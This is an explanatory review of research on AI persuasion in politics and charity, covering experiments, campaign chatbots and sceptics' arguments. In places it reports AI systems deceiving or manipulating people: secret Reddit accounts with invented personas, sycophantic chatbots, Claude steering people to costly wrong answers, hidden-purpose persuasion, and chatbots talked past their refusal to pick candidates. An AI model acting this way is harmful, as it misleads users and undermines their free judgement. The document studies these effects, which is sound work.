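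Other research suggests that AI's success with donors isn't limited to this contest. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two experiments in which participants read appeals and then divided bonus money between charities. Appeals written by AI raised more than appeals written by humans. They were static messages, so AI didn't need a long conversation to do well. Personalisation increased donations further in one experiment, while false personalisation reduced them in the other.

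Whether an AI or a human fundraiser is more persuasive can depend on how the story is told. Chicago Booth's *Who's asking?* reports a study by Talhelm and colleagues in which people said how many of 100 tokens they would donate. An AI fundraiser got 69.8 when it told the story in the first person and 44.8 in the third, while a human fundraiser got 50.2 in the first person and 74.7 in the third. These were stated intentions rather than actual donations, but they are a reason not to treat any single margin between AI and humans as fixed.

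### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Only about 15% of AI's effect on attitudes remained (1.9 points out of 12.9), and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving.

The 2025 British experiments had given reason to expect such a decline, although the effect in the conspiracy experiment had lasted better. Rand, who worked on both the conspiracy and the election experiments, told the news agency AFP that evidence of effects lasting even a month is comparatively rare in social science, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). By that standard, a remaining effect of 1.9 points from a single conversation is notable, but it is no bigger than the immediate effect many sceptics would have predicted.

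The fading also shrinks AI's lead over human experts from four points to about two at most, unless the conversations with the experts eventually backfired. The lead on the day of the conversation is therefore a poor guide to which persuader would have more influence on public opinion a year later.

Fading matters less when the persuader wants a single action, such as a donation or a petition signature, because the action still counts after the effect has faded. In an election, the persuasion would only have to last until the person voted. The follow-up doesn't change the result of the original contest. It is good evidence that one chat doesn't turn people into lasting donors, though it could have missed an effect of a penny or two.

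A persuader could also talk to the same person again, as Barnes argued in 2021. Participants in the first three studies could take part up to five times, but always on a different issue, so the results can't show whether a second conversation on the same issue would restore the effect or add to it.

### The researchers' caveats and other evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that all their conversations were in text, and that people may be more or less persuasive when others can see or hear them. Earlier research makes a large difference seem less likely. Political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that a £1 donation can't show how AI would affect choices with higher stakes, such as a vote or a large regular gift, and they repeat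 their earlier caveat about paid participants.

There is little sign so far that people protect themselves by dismissing arguments they recognise as AI-made, since labelling messages as AI-generated hasn't made them less persuasive.

Whether AI persuasion does harm depends partly on what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often AI replaces other persuasion and how often it reaches people who would otherwise have encountered none.

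They worry about concentrated influence partly because rich campaigns and governments might get the best systems first. Even with equal access, the companies that build the models could favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. But cheap advocacy could also help small charities, or people who go to court without a lawyer, compete with richer opponents.

Another team, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), tested seven recent models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive, as they were in the contest with experts, and xAI's Grok was the least. Kalla's canvassing research with Broockman supplies much of the sceptics' case, so this result is hard to attribute to ignorance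 of how weak campaigns usually are.

Paid experiments could also understate what AI can do, because ethics committees don't let researchers deceive people as freely as a real manipulator would. Linch cites a study in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have done better than about 98% of human users. The same model, GPT-4o, had scored at about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's tests, where paid raters judged written arguments.

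The Zurich accounts used invented personal histories, including those of a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and the researchers abandoned the study after a public backlash. The two percentiles measure different things, and people who post on that forum have asked to hear the other side. But the users weren't paid to take part and didn't know they were talking to AI.

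## 2025 and 2026: the cost of reaching voters and the use of chatbots in campaigns

By 2025 the sceptics' strongest remaining argument was about reach, because it applies however well AI argues.

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps in 1992. People have to receive a message, and pay attention to it, before they can accept it. In simplified form:

$$\text{people persuaded} = \text{people targeted} \times \text{share who receive} \times \text{effect on those who receive}$$

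Messages differ much more in the share of people they reach than in their effect on those people, according to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. A video that moves a million viewers by one point has as much total effect as a chatbot that moves 100,000 people by ten points. AI's reach depends on the chatbot, since a campaign's own may struggle to find users, but ChatGPT already has a huge audience.

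### What a persuaded voter costs

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, estimated the cost of both steps. They first tested acceptance. In December 2024 they randomly assigned about 5,200 Americans to watch an unrelated video, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presented itself as an AI to some people and as a human to others. The teacher and the chatbot both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay.

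The chatbot and the teacher each raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points straight away and about 5 points five weeks later. It made no difference whether the chatbot claimed to be human.

The video was much longer than a normal political advertisement, so the second experiment used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. It had 5,267 participants and used a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also added two issues, transgender people's use of toilets and a conservative argument against raising the minimum wage. The chatbot again had no advantage. The advertisements did slightly better on a five-point scale of agreement, and the two were level in the share of people they won over.

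To estimate the cost of the first step, the researchers tried three ways of recruiting people for conversations. They assumed each conversation would have the same lasting five-point effect as in the first experiment, so they divided the cost per conversation by 0.05 to get the cost per persuaded voter. The table compares the results with their estimate for unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost of each conversation or view | Cost per persuaded voter | Estimated total gain |
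|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms, no payment | $3.68 | $74 | Not estimated |
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 votes, if 130 million adults saw it |
| Prolific survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 votes, from all 110,000 US members |
| YouTube video advertisement | 5 cents | $100 | 21,000 votes, from 42 million viewers in a month |

The journal version, summarised in Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), puts the cost range for chatbots at $48 to $75 and concludes that ordinary methods are easier to use on a large scale.

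The lower price for chatbots depends heavily on two assumptions. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts what share of a YouTube advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, because campaigns so often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. They did not reduce the chatbot's measured effect. With the median answer, the YouTube figure would fall from $100 to about $7. They also used the $50 per thousand views that campaign staff reported paying in 2024, while Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10.

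Chen and colleagues describe the exercise as an attempt to set bounds and acknowledge that it may overstate the chatbot's cost-effectiveness. For example, people who came from the Meta advertisements engaged less than the survey panel did. The estimate is therefore poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper and better supports the sceptics, because even under such generous assumptions, chatbots were only about twice as cost-effective as advertisements.

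The "persuaded voters" in the table are also people who came to support a policy on college fees, not people who switched candidates. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, one chat raised the share intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate by 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points. If a third of that effect lasted, each additional vote would cost very roughly $340 to $790 at these prices. The earlier estimate of six net votes per $1,000 of television advertising is about $170 per vote. The comparison is loose because the studies count votes differently, but it suggests that chatbots may be an expensive way to win a presidential election.

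The conclusion about scale is less secure than it sounds. The paid Meta advertisement would gain more votes than the YouTube campaign only because the researchers assumed an audience three times as large. By the same method, a YouTube audience of 130 million would produce about 65,000 votes, close to Meta's 57,000. A campaign can easily buy tens of millions of views, whereas the Meta figure is extrapolated from an advertisement that 8,253 people saw and 102 responded to. Chen and colleagues think the Meta figure may be an upper limit, since people respond more readily to a university than to other organisations.

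### A result revised as models improved

In 2025 Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not pose a substantially greater threat than existing campaign methods, but added that each new model might change this. In March 2026 three of the six researchers, including Kalla, reported that newer models had overtaken campaign advertisements.

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues recruited 12,988 people for the first of two new experiments, which tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. On college fees for immigrants, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, and all four raised it by more than a campaign advertisement did (13.5 points).

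The evidence on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page. The researchers instead used the 9.7-point effect from their previous study, adjusted to 5.9 points to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, larger than either figure.

The second experiment, in November 2025, had 6,157 participants and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The chatbots always argued against the person's existing view. They won over between 12% and 19% of people, depending on the model, after subtracting the change in the control group. Nobody in this experiment watched an advertisement, and neither experiment checked whether the effects lasted.

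Better models may not fully explain the new result, because the instructions changed too. In the earlier study, the researchers told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability, as canvassers do, and it typically wrote fewer than 300 words in a conversation. In the new one, they told it either simply to persuade or to focus on information, and it typically wrote 614 words in the first experiment and 757 in the second. The earlier approach, known as deep canvassing, did worse than a plain instruction in the British experiments, so dropping it may account for some of the improvement. Running the old model with the new instructions would show how much.

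The new experiments also complicate the theory that AI is persuasive because it supplies more facts. Telling models to concentrate on information made no difference on average. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. In an exploratory analysis, people were persuaded more in conversations where the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a representative, but not in those with more sources and numbers. The researchers didn't assign these tactics at random, so the chatbot may have suggested action mainly to people who were already changing their minds.

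The revision strengthens the case for AI at the second of Zaller's steps, accepting a message, but not at the first, receiving it. If chatbots are now one and a half times as persuasive as advertisements and their effects last as well as before, the cost per persuaded voter falls from $48 to $74 to about $32 to $49. Campaigns still have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot. Chen, Kalla and Le now describe AI persuasion as a potential threat to democratic societies. One danger they have in mind is that someone could gain control of AI systems that people already rely on for political information, and so would not have to recruit them.

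### Campaign chatbots in the midterms

In 2026, several firms sold campaigns chatbots that could text voters. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports that a person nearly always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter replies. One firm, Convos, restricts its chatbot to the campaign's speeches, press releases and website. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, it then scores each voter's support from 0 to 100 so that the campaign knows whom to contact again.

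It is hard to say how common this was, because clients often don't want publicity. Convos worked with ten campaigns in 2025. It hoped for more than 100 in 2026 and had about half that number by July. Katie Harbath, a consultant who used to work at Facebook, told CBS News that campaigns seemed to be "still very much in the experimental stage".

The best-documented user is Vector Political, a Democratic firm that reported sending over 3 million texts and having over 35,000 conversations. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided (Wisconsin Public Radio, *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used a chatbot despite describing himself as mostly against AI. The table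 compares their response rates with that of Chen and colleagues' paid advertisement.

| Who was looking for conversations | Approaches | Responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector Political | Over 3 million texts | Over 35,000 conversations | About 1.2% |
| Group supporting Taylor | Over 1.1 million people texted | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Parsi's campaign | 23,000 texts | About 400 conversations | About 1.7% |
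| Chen and colleagues | 8,253 people who saw the advertisement | 102 conversations | About 1.2% |

These rates are similar even though the four used very different methods. They support the sceptics' view that a chatbot's skill at conversing does little to get a conversation started.

Marty Santalucia, a partner at Vector, told Javaid that a higher share of people, 5% to 10%, respond to the texts, though that may include people who reply only to ask the firm to stop. Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of those who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. One woman told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism, which she said she had never told anyone before. An hour of texting can include long gaps, but a few voters do engage at length, and experiments lasting six or nine minutes may underestimate the effect on them.

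Other people in the business doubt that AI can fix political texting. Jessica Alter, who runs a group that helps Democrats with technology, told Javaid that overuse had spoiled texting and that AI was a poor way to save "channels that people already hate". But she also told CBS News that chatbots might reach voters who don't want a stranger at the door. Nathan Rifkin, whose firm organises texting for progressive campaigns, thought the danger of a chatbot giving false information or saying something horrific in a candidate's voice outweighed the benefits.

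### From three million texts to votes

Vector's figures allow a rough calculation of how many votes such a programme might change. The result is illustrative, because nobody has measured how Vector's conversations affected the people who had them. It depends on these assumptions:

- Vector sent 3 million texts, each to a different voter, and had 35,000 conversations.
- Each conversation had the same effect on vote intentions as the pro-Harris chatbot in the American experiment, 2.1 percentage points.
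- A third of that effect remained after a month.
- The other side did nothing in response, and the conversations didn't affect turnout.

The calculation then runs as follows:

$$3{,}000{,}000 \times 1.17\% \approx 35{,}000 \text{ conversations}$$

$$35{,}000 \times 2.1\% \approx 735 \text{ changed vote intentions}$$

$$735 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 245 \text{ still changed after a month}$$

That is about one lasting change for every 12,000 texts, and Vector's clients would have shared those 245 votes. If every conversation took place just before the election, and the effects had no time to fade, the total would be 735 votes.

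The second assumption matters most, since a chatbot may do better in a race few people follow than in a presidential one. With Chen and colleagues' figures for college fees, 13 points at first and 5 after a month, the same conversations would change the minds of about 4,550 people, of whom about 1,750 would stay persuaded. That could decide a close local election if they all lived in the same district. The real figure could also be well below 245, because someone who answers a couple of texts sees much less of the argument than a paid participant does.

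A higher response rate would help only up to a point. Even if all 3 million people had talked to the chatbot, a lasting effect of 0.7 points would have changed 21,000 votes. In a contest as polarised as the presidential one, AI is limited by how few people it persuades as well as by how few it reaches.

### Voters who ask chatbots themselves

The argument about reach is much weaker when voters start the conversation. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, and 24% used them daily. Some 42% of adults used them to search for information and 13% to get news.

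Far fewer used them for the election. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of 5,273 adults surveyed in mid-October said they were using chatbots to find information about it. The figure was 11% among people under 50 and 4% among older people. Most of these users wanted to know where candidates stood or to check something they had heard, but 40% of them, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote. In May, 15% of registered voters had said they planned to seek political information from chatbots, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* The two polls questioned different populations, so the gap doesn't prove that people changed their plans.

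Chatbot queries suggest the same pattern. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes political scientist Jonathan Nagler's analysis of queries to Grok and ChatGPT. Between 5% and 18% were political, and people asked for facts much more often than for judgements such as whom to vote for.

Still, 8% of American adults is about 21 million people, or 600 times the number of conversations Vector reported. If ordinary chatbots all favoured the same party and had a tenth of the pro-Harris chatbot's effect, they would change about 44,000 vote intentions, compared with 735 for Vector. This is another hypothetical figure, but on these assumptions a slight bias in a popular assistant could matter more than a campaign's purpose-built persuasion tool.

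*After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have voted for* (2026), a study from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), examined whether an ordinary chatbot has such a bias. It recruited 160 people before the election and 167 in the week after it, all in five states with close Senate races. They put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. Two AI models rated each answer from −3 (favouring the Democrats) to +3 (favouring the Republicans).

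With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If that persuades people at all, it would tend to make each side more confident in its views, and the effects would largely cancel out in the vote count. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, similarly says in NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* that users may come away more confident without having learned much.

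ChatGPT's answers to a set of news questions also leaned towards the Democratic side, by an average of 0.9 points, both before and after the election. This could reflect bias, or news that was unfavourable to the party in power.

ChatGPT almost never recommended a candidate before the election. When participants named the issue they cared about most and asked whom to vote for, it picked someone in 2 of 576 answers. A week after the vote, when they asked whom they should have voted for, it picked someone in 34 of 616 answers, mostly choosing Democrats. The researchers can't tell whether the end of the election or the question's past tense caused the increase.

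People can get round that restraint. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to support. All five refused at first. When the reporters said they were in a hurry and asked for a quick list, all but Gemini named candidates who matched the supposed voters' politics. A voter who asks for the most left-wing candidate and gets a name has been helped to act on an existing opinion, so this is closer to the petition experiments than to changing a voter's mind.

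Chatbots may have more influence in minor races, where voters have few other sources of information. NPR interviewed people who used chatbots to research local candidates because local news coverage had shrunk. Some campaigns have responded by writing material for chatbots to find and repeat. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) describes a candidate for a transit board near Denver who found that chatbots had no information about his race. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election website, so that it would list the race. Reaching voters this way costs much less than texting them, but the candidate can't control how chatbots use the material.

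An ordinary chatbot can also affect an election without persuading anyone. In October, researchers tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on behalf of a nonprofit and found that 5.9% of answers about how to vote contained errors that could have led someone to miss a deadline or turn up on the wrong day. Anthropic objected that part of the research bypassed the normal version of Claude, which has more safeguards. The researchers said they had compared the two versions and found similar results.

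### No measured effect on votes

None of these surveys and audits measured whether a chatbot's answers changed anyone's opinion. The campaign firms' figures are counts of messages and replies. There is no known published field experiment on how a chatbot affects real votes, although firms may have run private tests.

Taylor won Wisconsin so easily that the result can't show whether the 10,000 replies contributed. The verdicts on AI after November are mostly about advertisements. Campaigns and their allies spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, NHPR reports, and more than 90% of that supported Republicans. Many of those Republicans lost, but they might have lost by more without the advertisements. One Democratic strategist blamed absurd content, such as a Trojan horse full of left-wing politicians. That would be a fault of those advertisements, not of AI persuasion in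 general.

An effect of the size calculated above would be too small to detect in election results, or in an experiment that texted a random half of the voters and compared the two halves. With a 1.2% response rate and a 2.1-point effect on those who respond, the average difference between the halves would be about 0.025 percentage points. Detecting that reliably with a simple comparison would take more than 60 million voters in each group.

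Researchers could run a much better test by assigning people at random after they reply, as Broockman and Kalla did when they had some Miami residents talk about recycling. Half the voters would get the persuasive chatbot and half would get one that only explained how to vote. A simple comparison would then need about 9,000 people in each group. Vector had enough conversations for that if about half of those voters answered a survey afterwards.

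## Where sceptics and their critics stand in 2026, and what would change their minds

Hardly anyone in this dispute now denies that AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. Sceptics and their critics still disagree about how much this happens outside experiments, what to compare AI with, and how much more persuasive it could become. Most of the argument falls into four overlapping positions, and a person could hold the first three at once. Some people who hold these positions have said what evidence would count against them. For the others, that has to be inferred from their arguments.

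### Simon: elections are safe, but trust may not be

Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, made his case in two articles for Transformer, an online publication about AI. The earlier one probably dates from the second half of 2025, since he describes two works from July of that year as recent. He wrote that AI was nowhere near skewing election results, because political views are hard to shift, attention is scarce, and people already find reasons to ignore politicians and newspapers they dislike. He expected people to treat chatbots the same way.

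In his earlier article, Simon called AI persuasion "challenging", but by September 2026 he was calling it the "easy" part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, he argues, and changing an opinion they already hold is harder still. His forecast barely changed, because he expects these obstacles to limit AI for the foreseeable future. He thinks they limit good uses too, so a health service trying to get people to stop smoking would have much the same trouble as a propagandist.

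The midterms are his best evidence. According to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* (2026), spending on AI-generated advertisements rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. Two of the Democrats they attacked, Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan and James Talarico in Texas, won anyway. Foreign campaigns also struggled to find an audience. Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X drew most of their attention from within their own circles.

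Hause Lin, who led the *Nature* experiments in which chatbots promoted candidates, thinks chatbots already threaten elections. In *Governing AI Persuasion*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, he argues that they could flip close contests. He reports that one in 11 Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney switched to him, and one in 13 switched to Pierre Poilievre after talking to the rival chatbot. He compares shifts of about ten points with the half-point to two points typical of advertising. This comparison overstates the chatbots' advantage, since one chatbot's average effect on all voters was only about five points.

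Swinging a close contest also takes more conversations than it might seem. Suppose a campaign texts all 50,000 voters in a district, 1.2% of them talk to its chatbot, and 5% of those switch from the rival candidate. That makes 600 conversations and 30 switches. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the total change is 60 votes. Some elections are that close, but a campaign can't know in advance which ones. Lin's argument becomes much stronger if people seek out chatbots on their own initiative.

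Lin doesn't say what finding would change his mind, but one of his proposals would help settle the question. He wants sponsors of political chatbots to record where the chatbots run and what instructions they have, and to give these records to election officials on request. If the records also included the number and length of conversations, researchers would no longer have to rely on what campaign firms choose to tell journalists.

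Tadepalli proposes a test that uses only election results and polls. If AI messages change minds late in a campaign, the side that uses them most should do better than the polls predicted. In 2026 Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI advertising, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is evidence against a large late effect from those advertisements. But polls can be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error in one direction could hide a one-point effect in the other. The test would be more useful if it covered many races and compared places where one side used AI heavily with places where neither did.

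Simon is more worried that governments, news organisations and social media platforms could damage trust by using AI carelessly, even when they mean to help. People in many countries already expect AI to make these institutions worse. Experts whom CNA interviewed after the midterms also thought the real harm might be deeper divisions and distrust. In the NHPR article, one Texan voter said that when a campaign shows him an AI advertisement, he concludes that the campaign doesn't care about its work.

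This evidence covers what people expect or say, and none of it measures whether AI has reduced trust. Simon's own scepticism also implies that if political attitudes are so hard to shift, a newspaper's clumsy use of AI may not shift them either. He could fairly answer that people judge an institution through years of dealing with it, which affects them more than a message from a stranger. An experiment could test this by telling some readers that their newspaper uses AI, or giving them a worse AI-written version of it, and measuring their trust months later.

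The earlier article doesn't name any evidence that would change Simon's mind about elections. His argument implies that he should reconsider if many people held long political conversations with persuasive chatbots without being paid to, and their opinions changed. He also calls AI's persuasive power "the least of anyone's problems" and worries far more about elected leaders who ignore the law.

### Tappin: compared with what?

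Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics who worked on the British persuasion experiments, argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026) that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done without it. He thinks people often overlook this alternative, which researchers call the counterfactual, when they describe chatbots as harmful. A different counterfactual can change the effect from harmful to beneficial.

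He illustrates this with a study in *Science* about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with their users. Participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who had a flattering chatbot were afterwards surer that they were right and less inclined to apologise than those who had an unflattering one. But in one of the experiments, the researchers had told the unflattering chatbot to regard the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Few people would otherwise discuss their quarrels with someone so critical. They would probably talk to a friend or a spouse, who might flatter them just as much.

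The same reasoning applies to a campaign. Take the experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le in which chatbots raised support for lower college fees for immigrants by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. Suppose a group that supports the policy invites 100,000 people to talk to a chatbot and 1.2% accept. Counting only the immediate effects, the result depends on what the group would have done instead:

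| Without the chatbot, the group would have | Supporters gained that way | Supporters gained with the chatbot | Difference the chatbot makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted nobody | 0 | 244 | 244 more |
| Shown the advertisement to 1,800 people who paid attention | 243 | 244 | Almost none |
| Shown it to 10,000 people who paid attention | 1,350 | 244 | 1,106 fewer |

The chatbot is equally persuasive in all three rows. In the last row, it replaces something less persuasive that many more people would have watched, so the group ends up with fewer supporters.

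The table still doesn't show whether anyone is worse off. Tappin points out that changing votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments isn't obviously harmful, and that political advertisements are full of spin and selective facts. If the chatbot makes fewer misleading claims than the advertisement, the 244 people may have reached their opinion in a better way than the 1,350 would have. Tappin adds that people should still want chatbots to do better than the average political advertisement.

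His argument also affects the law. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to a decision they "would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Companies that break the rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. But Tappin found no explanation in the Act or its guidelines of how to work out what the person would otherwise have decided. A court could compare the AI with no AI, with a different version of it, or with whatever the person would have read instead, and its verdict might depend on which comparison it chose.

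A critic can accept all this and still object that it considers each person separately. If one chatbot replaces a thousand different leaflets, friends and newspapers, each conversation might be slightly more accurate than what it replaced, but everyone would hear the same mistakes. Researchers would have to compare whole towns or countries to measure this harm, because it wouldn't show up in any single conversation.

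Tappin also acknowledges that as more people use chatbots, the alternatives to them change. For example, a friend you would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot. A comparison made in 2026 could therefore be out of date by 2030.

He wants a reliable record of what chatbots replace, for whom and how often. Website data can show that people click through to fewer articles when they see an AI summary, but not what they do offline, and surveys depend on memory. He suggests borrowing methods from social media research, such as asking people to abstain for a while or to keep diaries of how they spend their time. Concern would be better founded if such studies showed that political chatbots mostly reach people who would otherwise have heard no argument, or that they replace more accurate sources.

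### Narayanan and Kapoor: a limit on persuasion

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change society as electricity and the internet did, over decades and under human control. They make predictions that could test this view, including that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

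Their reason is that humans already do some tasks nearly as well as is possible. At noughts and crosses, for example, a supercomputer can only draw with a careful child. Similarly, even the cleverest forecaster can't remove chance from an election. Applied to persuasion, the argument would be that people have good reasons not to give away their savings and that no choice of words removes those reasons.

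The prediction is about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is narrower than "AI won't become superhuman at persuasion". Narayanan and Kapoor complain that many persuasion tests only ask participants whether they believe a claim, so participants give up nothing by being persuaded. Another test asked people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. The contest between AI and expert humans has the same limitation, because changing your mind about the monarchy requires no sacrifice and giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children isn't clearly against your interests.

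*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical response, argues that events are already disproving both predictions. On persuasion, it cites the experiment in which GPT-4 with personal information did better than human debaters, suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. The debate experiment doesn't bear on the prediction, since nobody acted against their own interests and the human debaters weren't trained. The suicides and the attempted assassination are much more serious and count against any claim that chatbots can't contribute to terrible decisions. But they don't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether a manipulative human would have done more.

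The quiz experiment is better evidence for the critics, because Claude beat human persuaders at steering people towards wrong answers that cost them money. Those people acted against their own interests, but only because they thought the answers were right. The human persuaders could earn bonuses but had no training, so the experiment falls just short of what Narayanan and Kapoor described. Repeating it with experienced salespeople and larger sums would be a fairly direct test.

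The prediction about forecasting is easier to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) explains that the share of questions someone gets right reveals little, because it depends on how hard the questions are. Researchers therefore have to compare forecasters with each other. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, December 2026) reports such a comparison on the forecasting platform Metaculus, with questions from May to August. A team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

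AI has matched a team of trained humans but hasn't meaningfully outperformed it, so the prediction still holds as worded. The critics were right about the direction of progress and, if anything, too cautious about its speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites a projection that AI would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027, though that projection used a different set of questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor should also expect a tie if humans are already near the limit, because chance would limit both teams in the same way. If bots stay level with professional forecasters through 2027 while improving at everything else, the idea of a limit will look much more plausible. If bots pull clearly ahead, the idea will have failed in forecasting, the easier of its two cases to measure.

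A limit on forecasting wouldn't prove that there is one on persuasion. Chance makes elections hard for anyone to predict, but a persuader can learn about the person it is talking to and try again. The limit may also be different for one person and for a crowd. A speech to millions has to suit all of them, so there may be little left to improve, while a private conversation can focus on the points where the listener is easiest to sway. Personalisation has added very little in experiments so far, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. But the AI that beat the debaters did so by supplying more claims than a human could type, so the limit on human persuaders may partly be their typing speed.

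Narayanan and Kapoor are unusual in having said what result would count against them, namely AI that meaningfully outperforms trained humans at persuasion. In 2025 they wrote on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that contradictory worldviews can each seem almost true by definition to the people who hold them, which is a good reason to make predictions. But "meaningfully" leaves room for argument, and the test would be stricter if they stated how large a lead over trained humans would count.

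### The case that experiments understate the danger

Other writers think today's experiments leave out the conditions in which AI would be most dangerous: months of contact, many AI systems working together, companies that control what everyone's assistant says, and AI that persuades people for purposes of its own. The argument for each is separate, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

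David Rand, a senior author of the 2025 papers in *Nature* and *Science*, makes the most cautious version of the case, which poses an open question rather than giving a warning. He told AFP, according to Vanguard, that researchers could still look for the "upper limit" of how far AI can change people's minds, and see how newer models perform. If successive models had the same effect in the same experiment, that would suggest the limit was near.

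Linch thinks experiments could be too reassuring because researchers can't lie and cheat as a real manipulator would. Linch also thinks people understand AI's persuasive ability much less well than its ability at mathematics or hacking, but still gives more weight to how little AI persuasion is visible in the world than to the experiments.

Most experiments also tell participants that they are talking to an AI, and some reveal that it will try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested such notices on 60 British policy issues where AI had previously been especially persuasive. Labelling the chatbot as an AI made little difference, but telling participants that it would try to persuade them weakened its effect on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. A manipulator can therefore gain from hiding its purpose, and experiments that disclose the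 purpose will not measure that gain. A short lesson in AI literacy can also weaken the effect, according to *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026).

### Eight weeks with a chatbot

The best test so far of hidden persuasion over a longer period is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), published on 26 November 2026. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

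Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about supporting the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

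This counts against the view that small nudges from an everyday assistant add up. A chatbot that hides its purpose may gain a few points per argument, but it can argue only when the subject comes up, and people don't often talk to an assistant about economic policy. The contrast would be somewhat smaller after another month, because the open conversation came last and its effect had little time to fade.

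But the estimate of the hidden effect isn't very precise. If the three groups were about equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 standard deviations. The hidden effect could then be anywhere from zero to a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that range.

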